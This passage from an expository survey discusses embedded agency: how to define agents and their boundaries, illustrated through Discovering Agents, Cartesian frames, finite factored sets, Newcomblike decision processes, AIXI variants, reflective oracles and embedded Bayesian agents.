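- Agents respond optimally to every intervention.
- An agent that has several equally good decision rules always picks the same one.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
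- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

The first assumption fails when a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then merges them into one agent. The fourth assumption excludes anything that responds like an agent without being one. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure can recover agents from a system with the right structure, but not that an arbitrary physical system has that structure.

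### What counts as the same system?

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not a policy that no longer learns.

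The boundary now has to extend back in time to include the agent's creation. In the comments on *discovering agents*, a forum post about the paper, Roman Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to include the history of their creation. A co-author of the paper tells another commenter that a spinal reflex similarly reflects a decision by evolution. The co-author hopes to define "proper agents", which can adapt without help from whatever made them.

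Whether a system is an agent also depends on what counts as its mechanism. Imagine a thermostat that checks whether the room warms up after it switches the heater on, and reverses its rule if the room cools instead. If its mechanism is the rule it currently follows, that mechanism changes when the heater is rewired to cool the room, so the thermostat is an agent. If its mechanism is the whole program, including the check, the mechanism stays the same and the thermostat is not an agent. A commenter on the post doubts that such questions have objective answers. The author replies that repeated trials provide a natural division, because what stays fixed within a trial but changes between trials is a mechanism. Leventov had already argued that this won't work for people, who can change their policy in response to a single event.

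Kenton and colleagues say that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. The variables in their example are a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
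| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some reinforcement learning programs have a "critic" that predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" that acts on those predictions. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents, while a coarser model contains only one. In the comments, the author expects that leaving out detail would not change whether a model contains any agents, but has no proof. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton et al., 2024), a later version of the abstract, says that the method discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

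### Is every part of agency relative?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues extend this relativity to agency as a whole. They adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each requires the observer to make a choice.

- **Individuality.** An agent needs a boundary, but most systems have several plausible ones. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Jiang's results show that the boundary can also affect an agent's optimal policy.
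- **Source of action.** An agent has to cause its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't act. Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* here, and conclude that the answer depends on the choice of causal variables.
- **Goals.** Every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a further principle to pick out meaningful goals.
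- **Adaptivity.** An agent has to adjust its behaviour to its inputs. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs seems adaptive, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input. The observer has to decide which changes count.

A *reference frame* is a set of four such choices. Since a system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame. They also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary.

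The examples show that a definition of agency leaves a choice open, but they don't rule out a good reason for making it one way. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, yet it is a matter of fact once someone has chosen a frame. Other facts, such as whether two cars collide, are the same in every frame. Jiang's guarantee for learning algorithms likewise stays the same when the boundary moves.

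The argument's strength also varies by condition. Under one frame, adaptivity seems to mean that the output varies with the input, and under the other, that the rule itself changes with experience. Whether a given policy meets each definition has a definite answer, so the disagreement may only be about the word "adaptive".

Abel and colleagues claim that a system can contain an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. For the source of action, the thermometer example does not establish this, because all three models of the thermometer contain an agent. The ordinary thermostat, modeled with and without its designers, is a better example, though one could reply that the two models describe different systems.

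### Some frames work better than others

A realist, who thinks that agency is a fact about a system, can answer that some frames predict behaviour far better than others. We can't predict anything new about the rock by supposing that its goal is to convince people that it is a rock, but the triangle's path is much less surprising if we suppose that it is heading for a balloon.

A large enough difference can also outweigh an observer's prior opinion. Suppose an observer initially thinks that only one triangle in a thousand is an agent. After watching the triangle go straight to a balloon, the observer puts the probability that it is an agent at about 0.49. If the triangle goes towards one balloon and then to another, the odds are about 700 billion to 1 in favour of an agent, provided that the observer allows agents to switch goals. This condition limits the realist's reply, because evidence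 can decide only between the hypotheses that the observer has chosen to consider.

Predictive success could also help us choose boundaries. If we drew a boundary around a thermostat's switch and a stone in the next garden, the stone would make the description longer without improving any prediction. But prediction doesn't decide whether the thermostat's sensor belongs inside. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, including it gives a different rule from leaving it out, but both rules predict the same behaviour. So the evidence rules out most boundaries, but we still have to choose among the rest.

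None of these methods has yet been used to make that comparison. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system, Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose inputs and outputs they already know, and Kenton and colleagues start with a list of variables.

Abel and colleagues suggest that frames could be chosen by their predictive or explanatory power, but find it unclear which principles for choosing are defensible. They acknowledge that they have neither a precise mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their main claim. Cartesian frames, despite the similar name, do not supply that definition, because they formalise only the division between agent and environment. Without a definition of which frames are legitimate, nobody can prove that some systems count as agents in all of them, or that none do.

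## Can inputs and outputs be derived instead of assumed?

To set up the standard loop, a modeller first lists the possible observations and actions. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to avoid starting with that list because an embedded agent, as he and Demski describe it, has no well-defined input and output channels. His *Cartesian frames* start instead with a set of choices and what would follow from each. The modeller then derives inputs and outputs as properties of those choices.

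A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds, W, is a triple (A, E, ·):

- A is the set of ways the agent could be, or its options.
- E is the set of ways the environment could be.
- The dot combines one member of each set into a world, so a · e is what happens if the agent is a and the environment is e.

If both sets are finite, everything fits in a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. The table has no labels for sensors, actions or time steps. An option might be a single movement or a plan for a whole year.

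Mathematicians had already studied such tables under the name Chu spaces. The tables also resemble the payoff tables of game theory, except that each cell contains a world instead of a payoff. A payoff table doesn't show the order of play, because each row is a complete strategy. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) compares the project to working out the order of play and what each player knew from the pattern of the cells.

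A set of worlds S stands for a property, such as "it rains". Garrabrant defines four things that can be true of it:

- S is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S.
- S is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that amounts to "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". This option must give the same world as a₀ whenever its result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't.

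Controllable properties play the part of outputs and observable ones the part of inputs.

### The umbrella

The main example in Garrabrant (2020), *Cartesian Frames*, is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Don't carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because one row ensures it and the other prevents it. It can prevent a soaking by carrying the umbrella, but it can't ensure one, because the sun might shine. It observes nothing. To observe the rain, it would need a row for "carry if it rains, otherwise don't", and the table has no such row. (Strictly, the set of all worlds and the empty set are observable in every table, but they carry no news.)

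If the agent sees the weather before it decides, it gains two conditional policies.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Don't carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Whether it rains is now observable, because for any two rows, the table also contains a row that combines the rain cell of the first with the sun cell of the second. The agent can now also control whether its umbrella matches the weather. Nothing in the table marks "carry" and "don't carry" as the basic actions. "Match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" could equally well be the basic actions, and "carry" would then be the conditional policy of matching in rain and mismatching in sun.

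In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) proves that an agent can observe S exactly when it can be split into two agents, where S always holds for the first and never for the second, and the environment determines which one acts. The agent that sees the weather splits into a rainy-day agent and a sunny-day agent with two options each, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 rows.

If a meteor might strike before the agent is born, the model needs a third column, with the same world, "meteor", in all four rows. The agent then no longer controls anything. To control S, it would need one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, which is impossible because both rows contain the meteor world. It can still ensure weaker properties, such as "either a meteor strikes or I have an umbrella". If the modeller assumes that no meteor will strike and deletes the column, the agent regains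 control.

The agent can still observe whether it rains and, oddly, whether the meteor strikes. If the meteor strikes, all the agent's options lead to the same world, so it can follow the instruction "if the meteor strikes, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" simply by doing a₁.

This column represents the falling anvil better than the standard loop does, because the modeller can give every option the same result there. It then makes no difference if a policy has the agent keep acting after the anvil lands. The modeller still has to know which environments are fatal.

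### No property is both controllable and observable

Suppose that some S were both controllable and observable, and pick any environment e.

1. Since S is ensurable, some option a₁ leads to S in every environment, so a₁ · e is in S.
2. Since S is preventable, some option a₀ never leads to S, so a₀ · e is outside S.
3. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that means "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁".
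4. If a · e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is outside S.
5. If a · e is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is in S.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such S exists. In the umbrella example, option a would be "if I have an umbrella, don't carry one; otherwise, carry one", which fails in the same way as "this sentence is false". The proof needs at least one environment. With none, an agent with any options would control and observe every property, because statements about all environments would automatically be true.

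The same argument shows that an observable property can't depend on the agent, so each column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it. This condition isn't sufficient, since rain meets it in the first table, where the agent can't see whether it's raining.

The theorem seems to conflict with ordinary life, where someone carrying an umbrella can look up and see it, because the table covers all of an agent's choices at once. An example is the earlier thermostat that switches the heater on, checks whether the room warms up and reverses its rule if the room cools. Over the whole period, the room's warmth depends partly on the thermostat's choices, so it isn't observable. But a modeller can move the first choice into the environment. The remaining agent decides only what to do next, and can make that depend on whether the room has warmed. As the modeller moves more past choices into the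 environment, the agent controls less and observes more. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes this as a hint of an arrow of time, in which the facts an agent can observe come before the facts it controls.

### The bystander who observes everything

If the environment determines both the weather and the umbrella, the agent has no choice, and the table has one row and four columns. Because a₀ and a₁ must then be the same action, the agent automatically follows any instruction of the form "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". It therefore observes every property and controls none. If the agent instead determines both, the table has four rows and one column, and the agent controls everything but observes nothing.

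Under this definition, a stone counts as observing events on the far side of the galaxy. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts this result on the grounds that, in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can make its choices depend on.

This is reasonable if "observable" means that ignorance of S never limits the agent. Someone with only one option loses nothing by not knowing S, and decision theory likewise gives no value to information that couldn't change a choice. But it is a poor account of sensing. Suppose a bystander without an umbrella watches the weather, then gains the option of carrying one but has to decide before looking outside. The rain was observable before and isn't now, though the bystander's eyesight hasn't changed. Plasticity, which measures how much observations influence actions, is zero for a stone. To look for agents using Cartesian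 frames, one would have to require at least that an agent's options lead to different worlds.

### Moving the boundary

Some disputes about boundaries disappear in this notation. The switch that heats when its reading is below 70°F and the switch-plus-sensor that heats when the air is below 68°F are the same row, because they lead to the same worlds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) also treats two tables as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, so two acts with the same result in every environment count as one act for the agent's purposes.

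The driving exercise is also somewhat less persuasive. If pressing a pedal always changes the car's speed, a driver who controls the pedal also controls the speed, and the modeller doesn't have to decide which is the output.

Any random errors the sensor makes have to go into the columns, even if the sensor is inside the agent's casing, because the agent doesn't choose them. They would also go there under Sutton and Barto's rule.

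Swapping the rows and columns of a Cartesian frame's table gives the frame's *dual*. In the umbrella example, the weather becomes the agent, which controls whether it rains, and the umbrella-carrier becomes the environment. Cartesian frames are therefore as symmetric between agent and environment as the standard loop.

A modeller can also describe the worlds in less detail, by merging worlds that differ only in ways that don't matter. This affects inputs more than one might expect. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It has six options:

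- Work out the answer and give it correctly, which makes the machine hot.
- Work out the answer and give the wrong one, which also makes it hot.
- Say "prime" without thinking, and stay cool.
- Say "not prime" without thinking, and stay cool.
- Waste energy, then say "prime".
- Waste energy, then say "not prime".

The AI can observe whether the number is prime if the description of the world leaves out heat, but not if it includes heat. With heat included, the AI would need an option in which it stays cool while answering "prime" for prime numbers and "not prime" for the others, but it can't get the answers right without heating up.

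The example applies widely because any physical agent that acts on information changes internally as it does so, and a sufficiently detailed description will record the change. At that level of detail, the agent probably observes nothing. It has inputs only relative to a less detailed description that leaves out how it processes them. Control depends less on the level of detail, because if both descriptions can express a property, the agent controls it in both or in neither.

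### Teams and their members

Cartesian frames can also describe agents inside other agents. Suppose two thermostats share a boiler, which fires if either calls for heat. Together they control whether it fires. For either thermostat alone, the other is part of the environment.

| | Other calls for heat | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Call for heat | boiler fires | boiler fires |
| Don't call | boiler fires | boiler stays off |

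A single thermostat can ensure that the boiler fires but can't prevent it from firing, so it doesn't control the boiler. It is a *subagent* of the pair. In general, one agent is a subagent of another if it takes part in a game whose outcome is the larger agent's choice. The subagent's environment consists of the rest of the larger agent and the larger agent's own environment.

The definition also covers an agent that has made a commitment. If a driver who can take the coast, the motorway or a country road rules out the country road, she becomes a subagent of her earlier self, with one row fewer. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* explains that a committed agent has fewer options, while a team member has less refined ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency combines commitment and team membership. The larger agent first commits to a subset of its options, and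 the subagent is then a member of that committed team.

One result is that agents can overlap without contradiction. For example, a personal assistant can be a subagent of both a sales department and the company that contains it. Hohwy objects that the extended mind would give us two overlapping agents. That is therefore not a formal problem, although the mathematics doesn't determine which of the two, if either, should be called the mind.

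### What the tables take for granted

Garrabrant and colleagues' most basic assumption is that an agent can choose freely from a set of options. Their theory describes what an agent could do, but not what it will do or what it wants. It also doesn't determine which parts of the world have options.

In the Game of Life, we can define a Cartesian frame whose options are the 512 possible starting patterns of a 3×3 block, whose environments are the starting patterns of the rest of the grid, and whose worlds are complete histories of the grid. In this frame, the block controls its own starting pattern, whether it actually starts out blank or as part of a computer. But it observes nothing, because every combination of block and surroundings gives a different history, so no option can match one option in some environments and a different option in the rest. To give the block inputs, the modeller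 has to treat some histories as the same world, and the laws of the grid don't determine which.

The definitions are also all-or-nothing. If a temperature sensor gives a wrong reading once in a billion times, the table needs a column for that case. The thermostat then has no option that heats exactly when the room is cold, so the cold isn't observable. Similarly, a heater that might fail is beyond the thermostat's control, however unlikely the failure. The modeller can delete such columns by assumption, but the table has no probabilities to show which are safe to delete. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* expresses the hope that derived notions of input and output will lead to approximate versions, and Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities as future work.

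Each Cartesian frame also has a sharp split between agent and environment. A modeller can place many different splits on the same set of worlds and compare them, which the standard loop doesn't allow. But within each frame, every option the agent has must combine with every environment to give a world, as if options and environments could vary independently.

### Finite factored sets

This last assumption bothered Garrabrant too. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant said that the function from options and environments to worlds seemed to need its own derivation, as did the idea that one can adjust the agent and the environment separately. Garrabrant's next theory, *finite factored sets*, starts with a finite set of possibilities and describes ways to break it into independent parts.

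A *factorization* is a set of questions about the world such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. In the umbrella example, the obvious factorization of the four worlds is "Is there an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?" But a third question, "Does the umbrella match the weather?", can replace either of these, because the answers to any two of the three questions determine the world. A factorization treats its own questions as basic and derives the others from them. If umbrella and rain are basic, the match depends on both and comes after them, whereas if umbrella and match are basic, the rain depends on those two and comes after them.

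Data can help to choose the basic questions, because Garrabrant mostly thinks of them as independent sources of randomness. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days and that someone carries an umbrella on 60% of days, whatever the weather. Their choice matches the weather on 30% of the days when they carry it and 70% of the days when they do not, so carrying an umbrella and matching the weather are not independent. Rain and matching the weather are not independent either, so only rain and carrying an umbrella can be the basic pair. If it rained on exactly half of all days, carrying an umbrella and matching the weather would also be independent, and the data would no longer determine the order.

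In this setting, subagency becomes a kind of conditional independence, close to the one that defines a Markov blanket. A member is a subagent of a team if, once we know the team's choice, we learn nothing more about the part of the world we care about from the member's choice. Garrabrant notes that this version, unlike the original, is symmetric between the member and the world, and may have lost something as a result. Each of the two thermostats is a subagent of the pair if they affect the room only through the boiler. If their electronics also warm the air whenever they call for heat, a thermostat's choice can tell us more about the room even when we know whether the boiler fired, so the modeller has to count that warmth as part of what the pair does.

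## What if the environment contains, copies or predicts the agent?

Cartesian frames assume that the agent's options and its environment can vary independently. This assumption fails if something in the environment can predict the agent well, because some combinations of option and environment then hardly ever occur. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

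You face two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a very good predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
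| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. For a theory of boundaries, it matters more that information about the agent has affected the contents of the opaque box before the agent acts.

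### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, extend the MDP so that rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. They call the result a *Newcomblike decision process*. In their version of the problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, and the transparent box holds 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

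p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever p is. Yet the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

An MDP with a single state has one expected reward for each action, but here an action's expected reward also depends on the agent's policy. Suppose the agent chooses by coin toss. Taking one box earns an average of 5 and taking both earns an average of 10, so in an MDP fitted to this data, the best policy is to always take both, with an expected reward of 10. But if the agent adopts that policy, the opaque box is always empty and the agent gets 5. Using the whole history as the state doesn't help either, because the contents of the box depend on the policy itself.

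Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can still model a predictor that forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, as long as the agent can't randomise in a way that the predictor fails to foresee. They think a predictor that forecasts the agent's policy is more realistic for software, which can act unpredictably on each occasion even when others know its source code and therefore the probabilities of its actions.

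This can happen simply because people learn from experience how an agent behaves. Suppose a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same way every day, and the manufacturer finds that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. The manufacturer then makes every car careful. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, so journeys become slower and some of the safety benefit disappears.

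Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate, such a learner can settle only on a *strongly ratifiable* policy. Every action in such a policy is at least as good as the alternatives, given how the environment responds to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so a learner that keeps exploring either never settles or settles on taking both boxes and gets half the reward it could have had. A learner that stops exploring may still settle on taking one box, because its estimate for taking both is no longer accurate.

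A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, you choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts you will be. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An agent that nearly always picks the action it currently rates highest can't give both cities equal probability, so its policy never converges. Agents that favour actions with higher estimated values, and gradually strengthen that preference, do better in experiments if they strengthen it slowly. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even these agents almost surely never converge.

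One could restore the boundary by treating the entire policy as the action. The agent then submits p, the environment returns 5 + 5p on average, and nothing passes between them outside the interface. Earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues shows that learners which assign values directly to policies converge on the best one they consider. However, there are far more policies than actions, and an agent with two actions and ten situations already has 1,024 deterministic policies to try. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent even in situations that never arise. They argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only if it reflects on its own behaviour, and they propose measuring that ability by testing agents on a battery of them.

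### What AIXI takes as given

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* introduced AIXI, the idealised Cartesian agent that Demski and Garrabrant contrast with Emmy. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program could simulate. Each starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment that takes 100 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave that percept, then rescales the results. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best actions later. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*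 (2009) calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to approximate.

The boundary is part of how AIXI represents a hypothesis, which has the form

ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ),

the probability that the environment produces these percepts when the agent takes these actions. The actions come after the double bar, as inputs from outside. No hypothesis gives a probability to an action, so AIXI can't treat its own actions as evidence about the world it lives in. Nor can any hypothesis represent a falling anvil as the end of AIXI's own reasoning, because AIXI always assumes that its future actions will come from the same perfect planner.

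AIXI also can't have an accurate hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. Computing AIXI's choices is harder than simulating any environment on its list, so no program on the list can simulate a second AIXI. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. Solving it means finding a large class of strategies that includes the best strategy for a player who is unsure which member of the class the others are using.

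### Predicting actions and percepts together

An obvious way to model AIXI as part of its environment is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study such an agent, which they call *joint AIXI*. Each of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and joint AIXI combines these hypotheses to predict the next percept from the history and its latest action. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

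This makes an action evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and give the action "press the button" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If joint AIXI presses the button, the first hypothesis's weight rises to 0.9 before any percept arrives. Under AIXI, both weights stay at 0.5. Joint AIXI thus follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes.

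Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment, which copies each action back as the next percept. They show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, because the probability it gives to the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. If that level is 0.9, for example, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts is multiplied by 0.9 or less infinitely often, so it shrinks to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture, by contrast, always gives the whole run at least some fixed positive probability, because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses.

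The cause is that some programs in the universal distribution stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. *Normalising* the distribution means dividing each probability by their sum. If joint AIXI gives the correct percept 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, normalising raises the first figure to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, after normalisation, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Together, the two results imply that in the copying environment joint AIXI keeps giving a substantial probability to the sequence ending at that point, rather than to the wrong percept.

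Both theorems allow the actions to come from an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices, like AIXI's, lie outside its list of hypotheses. But the action sequences that defeat joint AIXI can't be computable, and it might never produce one, so it is unknown whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive theorem extends to environments with randomness. The theorem also covers only the percepts that follow actions actually taken, while planning requires predictions about the actions that the agent decides against as well.

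They mention another mixture that avoids the first problem. Its hypotheses also predict actions and percepts together, but their weights depend only on how well they predict percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it can learn to expect copying. However, it no longer treats past actions as evidence.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

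*Reflective oracles* address the grain of truth problem. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed the idea from earlier work by Paul Christiano. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult while they run. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even when that program consults the same oracle.

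When a reflective oracle is queried about whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above p, it may answer at random if the true probability is exactly p. This lets it avoid contradiction even when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always returns yes, the program never outputs 1, and if it always returns no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong in both cases. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

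*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face. In an infinitely repeated game whose rules they know, players with such beliefs come to predict one another and approach a Nash equilibrium, so that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. For games with unknown rules, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proved a similar result about players who repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true (Thompson sampling).

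An ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge on a reflective oracle's answers, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach. They see its unlimited computing power as the main drawback, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would think about improving its own hardware or code.

The environment can now contain other agents as capable as the agent itself, but the boundary between agent and environment remains. In the construction by Wyeth and colleagues, each player's environment depends on the other players' strategies and not on the player's own. In a one-off game against an exact copy of itself, such an agent treats the copy's move as fixed and considers only the effect of its own move.

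*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a model of the agent itself. The agent is uncertain about its own policy and learns about it by observing its own actions. To choose an action, it estimates the reward from taking each possible action and then acting as it predicts it will, so it plans only one step ahead. As its choices improve, its self-model predicts better choices, which makes the reward estimates more useful.

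Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) endorses a criticism that their proof makes unjustified assumptions, and proves that a version that occasionally acts at random is nearly optimal. The original argument also needs a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own, and reflective oracles can provide one. Even with such a class, the agent keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about a copy of itself in the environment by observing its own actions.

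### The agent as part of the environment's memory

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the separation more thoroughly. It first lets the environment read and rewrite the agent's program and memory, while an outside device still runs the program. This alone rules out a learner that eventually does as well as any other in every environment, because for any agent, some environment detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

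In the second step, the environment also runs the program. One can picture it as a computer with several memory tapes, one of which holds the agent. If πₜ is what that tape contains at time t, the value of a starting program is the expected total of

γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ)

over all times t, where u scores the contents so far and γₜ determines how much each moment counts. The environment's own rules give the probability of each πₜ. The best agent is the starting program of at most l bits with the highest value. The formula contains no actions or observations.

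Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The starting program is the pattern in a square of l cells, and the score is 1 for as long as a chosen part of the pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. If l is 9, there are 512 possible patterns, and none can do much to protect a 2×2 heart from an incoming glider. A much larger square might hold machinery that detects gliders and avoids or destroys them. Nobody has to specify which cells are the sensors, because a pattern with sensors gets a higher score if it lasts longer.

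Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary may blur or vanish once the grid starts to run. The heart can drift away from its original cells, and πₜ then just picks out whichever part of the world the score depends on. They also say that only whoever picks the starting program has a genuine choice. So the Cartesian line has moved to the first moment, where it separates a designer who can choose freely among programs from the world that will run them. Orseau and Ring accept that the designer is also part of that world, but their formula doesn't describe this.

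Wyeth and Hutter agree that the most extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but find that it assumes too little to be clearly useful as a theory of intelligence. An agent that sees its future self as an ordinary part of the world also faces new difficulties. In work summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that an agent that reasons naively about later versions of itself can put off an important task forever.

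### Playing against a twin

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep actions and percepts but give the agent hypotheses about whole *universes*, each of which describes how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does. Like joint AIXI, an *embedded Bayesian agent* updates its beliefs on its own actions. Unlike joint AIXI, it has a class of hypotheses that includes the universe it is actually in. Meulemans and colleagues construct this class using either reflective oracles or a related device of their own. With it, the agent's predictions of itself and of others converge to the truth.

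The agent can thus reason that similar agents behave similarly. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent assigns probability α to the other player being an exact copy of itself. If the other player is not a copy, it cooperates with probability c, whatever the agent does.

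- If the agent cooperates, it expects 2α + (1 − α) × 2c.
- If it defects, it expects α + (1 − α) × (1 + 2c).

The first figure exceeds the second by 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Two copies playing a repeated game can learn from each other's moves that they are copies. In an example by Meulemans and colleagues, both agents care only about the current round and start with the same beliefs. Suppose α, the probability they initially assign to facing a copy, is 0.2, and a strategy drawn at random from their prior has a probability of 0.5 of defecting in the first round, 0.3 of defecting in both of the first two and 0.2 of defecting in all of the first three. Both agents begin by defecting, which raises the probability of a copy to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. It rises to 0.45 after the second round and 0.56 after the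 third, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on.

If a tenth of the prior's weight belongs to strategies that always defect, agents who start with α at or below 1/11 will defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This seems reasonable for two programs built the same way, but less obviously so for two people, who are never exact copies.

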